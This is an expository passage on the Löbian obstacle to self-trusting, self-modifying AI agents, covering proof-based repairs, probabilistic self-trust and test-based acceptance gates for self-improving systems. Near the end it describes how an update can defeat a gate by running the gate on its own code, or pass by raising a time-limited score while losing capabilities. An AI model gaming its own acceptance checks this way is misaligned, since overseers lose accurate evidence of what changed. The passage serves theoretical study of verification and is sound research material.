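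So every agent in the line accepts a proof that ZF is inconsistent. How much harm this does depends on the goal. A consistent theory that contains PA never proves a false sentence of the form "every number passes this mechanical test", because PA would prove any counterexample. In a world that a computer could simulate, "the machine never catches fire" has this form, so an agent's proof of it is reliable. "The button gets pressed at some point" does not have this form, and the procrastination paradox returns. Each agent's theory contains the schema for its successor's theory, and each agent can prove that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will, so all of them can put off pressing it.

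Fallenstein and Soares describe a version without the false theorem. It uses an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the soundness schema for the next, restricted to sentences of the "every number passes" form. They show that this restriction still allows for an agent that values later rewards less than earlier ones. Such an agent can compare two plans by adding up rewards to some finite time and allowing for the most that could come afterwards. The claim that one plan does at least as well as the other then takes this form, because it means that every pair of finite times passes a test. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) restates an earlier proof by himself and Fallenstein in terms of causal graphs, and shows that agents of this general kind can tile in environments with a suitable causal structure.

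### Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism

The paper's other repair, by Benja Fallenstein, lets every agent use the same theory. It adds to the language a symbol κ for a natural number and leaves its value unspecified. The new axioms are

if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The theory refers to its own proofs, but it stays sound because each use of the axiom lowers the number in the conclusion by one. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, because their condition κ > 0 fails. If all the axioms are true when κ is some number n, then everything the theory proves is also true when κ is n. So if the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of κ, so any theorem that doesn't mention κ is true.

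An agent with this theory acts if it can prove that its action is safe for κ steps. Its successor, one step later, will act only if it can prove that its own action is safe for κ steps. If κ > 0, the first agent can conclude from this that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one step, which brings the total to κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. So the agent can approve a successor with exactly the same theory and rule, and the successor can do the same.

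From outside, we can see that κ could be any number, so a line of such agents is safe for as long as we like. The agents can't draw this conclusion because they reason only about safety for an unknown finite number of steps, and it is hard to say what κ would mean to a rational agent that believed the theory. The method also doesn't carry over to goals such as getting the button pressed within κ steps, because it relies on the goal being trivially met when κ is zero, as safety is.

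### Weaver's proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a formal system could meet the demand for quantified belief. Writing in December 2013, after a MIRI workshop on reflection in logic, Weaver proved that no consistent system can do so in general if it contains PA and has axioms a machine can recognise.

To prove this, let S be such a system, and let A(g) be the sentence "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". Reasoning in S, take any number g. If g does not code such a proof, a finite computation shows this, so S proves A(g). If g does code such a proof, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). So S proves "for every g, S proves A(g)". If S met the demand, it would also prove "for every g, A(g)", which means that S is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, S would then be inconsistent.

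Weaver's proof doesn't refute the paper's repairs, because they provide something slightly different from what it rules out. In Herreshoff's sequence, an agent can infer "for every g, A(g)" from "for every g, the *next* theory proves A(g)". Weaver's argument then shows only that each theory proves the next one consistent, as the construction intended. In Fallenstein's theory, the same argument yields "if κ > 0, this theory is consistent", and the theory can't prove that κ > 0. Neither repair gives an agent unconditional quantified belief about its own theory, and Weaver's proof shows that no other system can.

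Weaver instead changes what counts as permission to act. He adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. One of his axioms, capture, is "if A, then A is assertible". He leaves out the converse, "if A is assertible, then A", because adopting it would mean assuming that every justification is sound, including any that relied on the converse itself. He also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false.

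The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" shows why he needs these restrictions. If we assume the sentence, then by capture it is assertible, which contradicts the assumption, so we can reject the sentence. With the converse axiom, we could then infer that the sentence is not assertible. But that is the sentence we just rejected, so we would have a contradiction. Without the converse axiom, the argument doesn't reach this contradiction.

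A system with Weaver's axioms proves that all its own theorems are assertible by starting from the assertibility of its axioms and working through a proof line by line. Weaver shows that if the original arithmetic is sound, the extended system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that such a sentence is assertible. He then adds a rule that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". Suppose an agent proves that every A(n) is provable. It can infer that every A(n) is assertible. Another of Weaver's axioms then lets it infer that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible, so it can take any action that "for every n, A(n)" permits. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, since the agent never infers that A is true from the fact that A is provable.

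Trusting a successor remains harder than self-trust. Weaver suggests keeping the second agent as an assistant that proves theorems but can't act, or limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. For successors that do act, he introduces numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. The first agent acts if it can prove that its action makes it assertible that the goal is assertible, and so on, through κ₁ layers. The second agent needs only κ₂ layers, and the first agent's trust in the second agent's proof supplies the missing one. No ordinary numbers can decrease forever, although any finite part of the list has ordinary values. Weaver calls the paper's two constructions clever but nonstandard in flavour, admits that his own is too, and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless someone restates the problem.

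### What the authors claimed for it

In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say they don't expect the difficulty to block AI. In his announcement, Yudkowsky calls the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He chose first-order logic, which represents most of the world badly, because it has well-developed tools for reasoning about proofs. He compares the work to describing a program that would play perfect chess given unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a working chess computer, but someone who can't give it hasn't understood the game.

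He also explains that he wants proofs because an AI that rewrites itself many times needs a risk of disaster that doesn't build up with each rewrite. If every rewrite carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred rewrites would be about 63%. Testing can't easily push the risk of each rewrite low enough. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, however many steps it has, and a computer chip is predictable enough for proofs about code to be useful. But he concedes in the discussion below the announcement that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the Löb problem brings anyone closer to building a safe AI.

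The paper describes its treatment of agents that reason with probabilities as very crude, and it leaves open what rule such an agent should use when it modifies itself. It also states, but does not solve, a problem for agents with limited computing power. Abram Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) continues the work on tiling but no longer ties the idea to proofs. Under its definition, a set of properties tiles if, whenever an agent and its successor both have them, no self-modification will change them.

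## Whether the theorem applies to real reasoners

The Löbian obstacle arises for agents that act only on proofs. People and today's AI systems don't reason that way, so applying Löb's theorem to them requires extra premises. The logician Raymond Smullyan worked these out in a 1986 paper, "Logicians who reason about themselves", and a 1987 book of puzzles, *Forever Undecided*. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) explains that Smullyan saw an exact parallel between a system that proves sentences and a logician who believes them.

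Smullyan liked to set his puzzles on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose a logician goes there to take a cure. Her doctor has told her that the cure will work if she believes it will, and she believes the doctor. A native then tells her, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, the cure will work." She reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I come to believe he is a knight. Then I will believe what he told me.
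2. I will also be aware that I believe he is a knight, so I will conclude that the cure will work.
3. By the doctor's rule, the cure will then work.
4. So if I believe he is a knight, the cure will work. That is what he told me, so he is a knight.
5. Now I do believe he is a knight, so the cure will work.

If we read □ as "she believes", the doctor's rule is □C → C and the native's remark is the sentence L from Löb's proof. Nothing here depends on medicine. If she accepts "if I believe it, it's true" about every sentence, the same argument can lead her to believe anything. It needs four premises:

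- **Logic:** she draws the consequences of her beliefs and knows that she does.
- **Awareness:** when she believes something, she believes that she believes it, and she knows this about herself.
- **Self-reference:** she can consider a sentence that works like the native's remark.
- **Blanket trust:** she accepts "if I believe it, it's true" for every sentence, and accepts it with certainty.

### Logic, awareness and self-reference

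A reasoner needs only enough logic to follow the five steps of the argument above. They don't need to believe all the consequences of their beliefs, which nobody does.

Limits on time and memory are a more serious objection. PA can prove any particular proof sound by checking it, so it can do the same for all its proofs up to a fixed length, say a million symbols, by checking every list of sentences that short. But a proof that does this is itself vastly longer than a million symbols. An agent that relied on it would have to give its successor a much smaller limit than its own, so successors would again get weaker until the chain ended.

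A general argument covering every limit at once would avoid this, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that a version of Löb's theorem still applies when resources are finite. Suppose a system proves, for every large number k, "if p(k) has a proof within the limit for k, then p(k)". If the limit grows fast enough with k, the system already proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

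The logician Sergei Artemov argued in 2019 that consistency, as mathematicians ordinarily mean it, is a claim about each derivation separately. He gives a method, using only the means of PA, for proving that any given derivation in PA does not end in a contradiction. This does not give a proof of the single sentence "no number codes a proof of a contradiction", which by Gödel's theorem PA still cannot prove. An agent judging a successor needs a general sentence of that kind, because the successor has not yet found its proofs.

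Ahrenbach shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which include the awareness premise, become inconsistent when sentences can refer to themselves. He proposes two logics without the premise, in which an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. In one, an agent may believe φ only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows φ. The other requires only that the agent's knowledge doesn't rule this out.

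This works for belief but not for knowledge. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let g be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know g". If the agent knew g, then g would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know g, which proves g. By the rule, the agent then knows g, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't use the awareness premise. It fails for belief because Ahrenbach has no axiom that beliefs are true.

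Even for belief, dropping the assumption of awareness is more reasonable for people than for machines. People often fail to notice what they believe, but a program can keep a record of its conclusions and look them up.

One could also forbid self-referring sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people understand such sentences and that game theory uses one to define common knowledge. On this definition, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. Standard logics of knowledge include common knowledge without contradiction, which weakens the example. A better reply is that any agent that can do arithmetic and reason about its own program can construct L by Gödel's method.

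Smullyan called a reasoner modest if, instead of having blanket trust in its beliefs, it trusts only those it has reasons for. This is close to what Yudkowsky recommended in 2008. Modesty is enough for a reasoner working alone, but the agents in the 2013 paper needed to trust conclusions they had not yet seen. Most later work therefore keeps some general trust and gives up certainty.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

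Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilities. Take a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, and knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Let F be "0 = 1". The system proves "not F", so it can prove that it gives "not F" at least 99%, and therefore that it gives F at most 1%. It follows that the system proves

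"if I give F at least 90%, then F",

because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held here, the system would have to prove F. Instead it refutes F. PA can't prove the corresponding sentence about its own proofs.

Löb's proof fails for a system that knows its own probabilities only approximately. It fails at double boxing, the step from "φ is provable" to "it is provable that φ is provable". Suppose the system accepts "if I assign Q at least 90% probability, then Q", and let L be the sentence "if I assign L at least 95% probability, then Q". Löb's proof would next derive L. But a system that assigns L at least 95% may be sure only that it assigns L at least, say, 94.9%. With this slack, the system can derive only "if I assign L at least 95.1% probability, then Q", which is slightly weaker than L. The slack can be as small as we like, but if it were zero, the proof would go through.

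Armstrong's argument assumes that a system can reason about its own probabilities without contradiction. Paul Christiano had proposed a principle for this, which Yudkowsky announced in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Under this principle, if the probability a system assigns to φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does.

Yudkowsky tests the principle on the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call the sentence W.

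- If you gave W 20%, you would be certain that you gave it less than 30%. So you would be certain of W and would give it 100%.
- If you gave W 50%, you would be certain that you gave it more than 30%. So you would be certain that W is false and would give it 0%.
- The only value left is exactly 30%. If you knew that this was the exact value, you would know that W is false, and the contradiction would return.

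Christiano's principle blocks that last step because it never makes you certain of an exact value. You are certain that your probability for W is above 29.99% and below 30.001%, but you think there is a 30% chance that it is slightly under 30%. That is also the chance that W is true, so there is no contradiction.

A fixed-point theorem shows that probabilities with this property exist, but it doesn't give a way to compute them. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved, because nobody had a computable version or a worked example of an agent that used these probabilities to modify itself.

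*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a computable reasoner called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day as it calculates. Its probabilities work like market prices, and no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. The paper's self-trust theorem states roughly that if the inductor supposes it will give φ a probability above 80% on some later day, then on that supposition it already gives φ at least about 80%. This is a probabilistic relative of the soundness schema, applied to the inductor's own later beliefs. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, so it may fail on any particular day, and it covers beliefs, not actions.

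### Theorems about trusting one's own decisions

Demski and colleagues extend the idea to actions. In their model, an agent has a policy that assigns an action to each possible observation, and some actions rewrite parts of that policy. They look for conditions under which the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. All their theorems assume some form of fairness, meaning that the outcome depends on what the agent does, not how it decides.

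Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. It never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because for every self-modifying policy, another policy produces the same behaviour without self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice, so it has no later decision to trust.

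In another version, the agent chooses each action separately and can have good reason to change itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does better by pressing red each time, and it ends up with $5. It would earn $10 if it rewrote itself to press green both times.

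The second theorem assumes that no such problems arise. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to the agent believing its own decisions are good.

The third theorem comes closer to the goal of the 2013 paper. In it, the agent knows which rule it will use later but not which actions the rule will select. Rewriting a later choice amounts to making that choice now. If the agent expects its later self to choose at least as well as it would now, it gains nothing by rewriting the choice.

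The proof depends on severe restrictions. Each self-modification may change the response to only one observation and may not trigger further self-modifications. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

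The theorems also allow an agent to be indifferent between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone. The second and third largely assume that the agent trusts its later decisions. Löb's theorem no longer rules out that trust, but these results don't yet show what would justify it. Demski still prefers this approach. He has written that he lost interest in the Löbian one because probabilistic results look strong enough and their solutions less suspicious.

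### Does an agent need such a proof?

In a LessWrong discussion in November 2013, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, questioned whether the obstacle mattered. He said that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without proving themselves sound, and that he had seen no argument that AI would be different. He also pointed out that researchers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no general procedure can decide those facts for every program.

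Christiano replied that people's success doesn't make the problem uninteresting, because nobody yet understood a formal framework that captures reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality." He was happy for an agent to reach justified beliefs about itself by any means, including generalising from experience. Elsewhere he wrote that no one expects an AI's failure to handle the Löbian obstacle to cause a catastrophe. He valued the obstacle as a precise problem that any consistent account of reflective reasoning has to solve.

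Part of that larger gap was still open years later. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study arguments that support a conclusion without proving it. For example, to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2, mathematicians treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as unrelated until someone finds a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a formal version of such reasoning should have, and they know of no method that has them all.

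Benja Fallenstein answered Steinhardt with a thought experiment in which a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would either end up broken or with different values, or stop because ordinary reasoning couldn't make it confident enough in each change. To keep the total risk of a billion changes below 1%, the average risk per change would have to be around one in a hundred billion. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach such confidence except formally verified proofs.

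Steinhardt's alternative was for the AI to choose a new decision procedure that is easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every possible transition between them. Questions about such a finite model are always decidable. More generally, the AI could require a proof that each proposed change is safe.

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from requiring a proof for every change, and that the Löbian obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. Undecidability means that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program. As Steinhardt said, we can still analyse plenty of useful programs. The Löbian obstacle concerns one particular successor, which is almost identical to the original agent and still acts only on proofs.

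Fallenstein is right about the mathematics. Steinhardt's finite model works because a successor that simple doesn't search for proofs of its own. But Steinhardt's suggestion also points to a way to avoid the obstacle, by keeping the procedure that checks changes out of the agent's reach. The agent can then rewrite everything else without proving the checker sound. Fallenstein's argument matters only if the agent must eventually rewrite the checker too, or if no fixed checker short of formal proof can make the risk of each change small enough.

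### How self-improving systems accept changes

The self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly rely on tests rather than proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, named after it, evaluates changes to its code by testing them.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical certificate. Their method compares a proposed version with the current one on fresh samples and accepts it only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. The designers limit the risk of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, and each attempt uses up part of that limit. With a limit of 5%, the first attempt might get 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The shares shrink fast enough that their sum stays within 5%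 however many attempts there are.

This partly answers Fallenstein's worry about billions of changes. Suppose a change raises the average score by one percentage point, and we want a 90% chance of accepting it. By one of the paper's formulas, about 240,000 paired comparisons are enough on the first attempt and about 1.3 million on the billionth. The evidence required for each test therefore grows slowly, though a billion such tests would still require a great many comparisons.

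Looser testing did badly in simulations by Wu and colleagues, in which a numerical program went through 40 rounds of proposed changes in each of 2,000 runs. When the program adopted every change that looked better on eight sample tasks, it adopted at least one that wasn't an improvement in 76.5% of the runs.

The guarantee covers only the score the designers chose, so it does not show that an agent has kept its values. It also requires that no proposed change can alter a protected layer, which contains the evaluator and the record of risk already used. Changing that layer needs a separate argument, so the method can be used without settling whether the system should trust its own standard of evidence.

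Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement to a program and reject every other update. A gate is a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. For any gate, and a current program that fails some task, there is a replacement that first runs the gate on its own code. It then fails the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts an update that isn't an improvement or rejects one that is. The limit still holds if the gate is randomized or its code is hidden.

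This result rests on undecidability rather than Löb's theorem. It rules out a gate that classifies every possible update correctly, whereas Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. A gate can easily avoid one kind of error, for example by rejecting everything. A gate that accepts only updates that come with a proof of improvement in a sound system never accepts a bad one, but Moser and colleagues show that it rejects infinitely many good ones.

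Bounded testing removes the dilemma. If the gate tests a fixed number of proposals and counts only what each program achieves within a time limit, it can run them all and find an improvement whenever there is one. The self-referring replacement fails because running the gate takes longer than the time limit.

But the gate then measures only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues describe a program that can solve ten tasks, all too slowly to count. Each update makes it solve one more task quickly but leaves it unable to solve another. Each update passes the gate because it raises the time-limited score. After five updates, that score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. They recommend occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.
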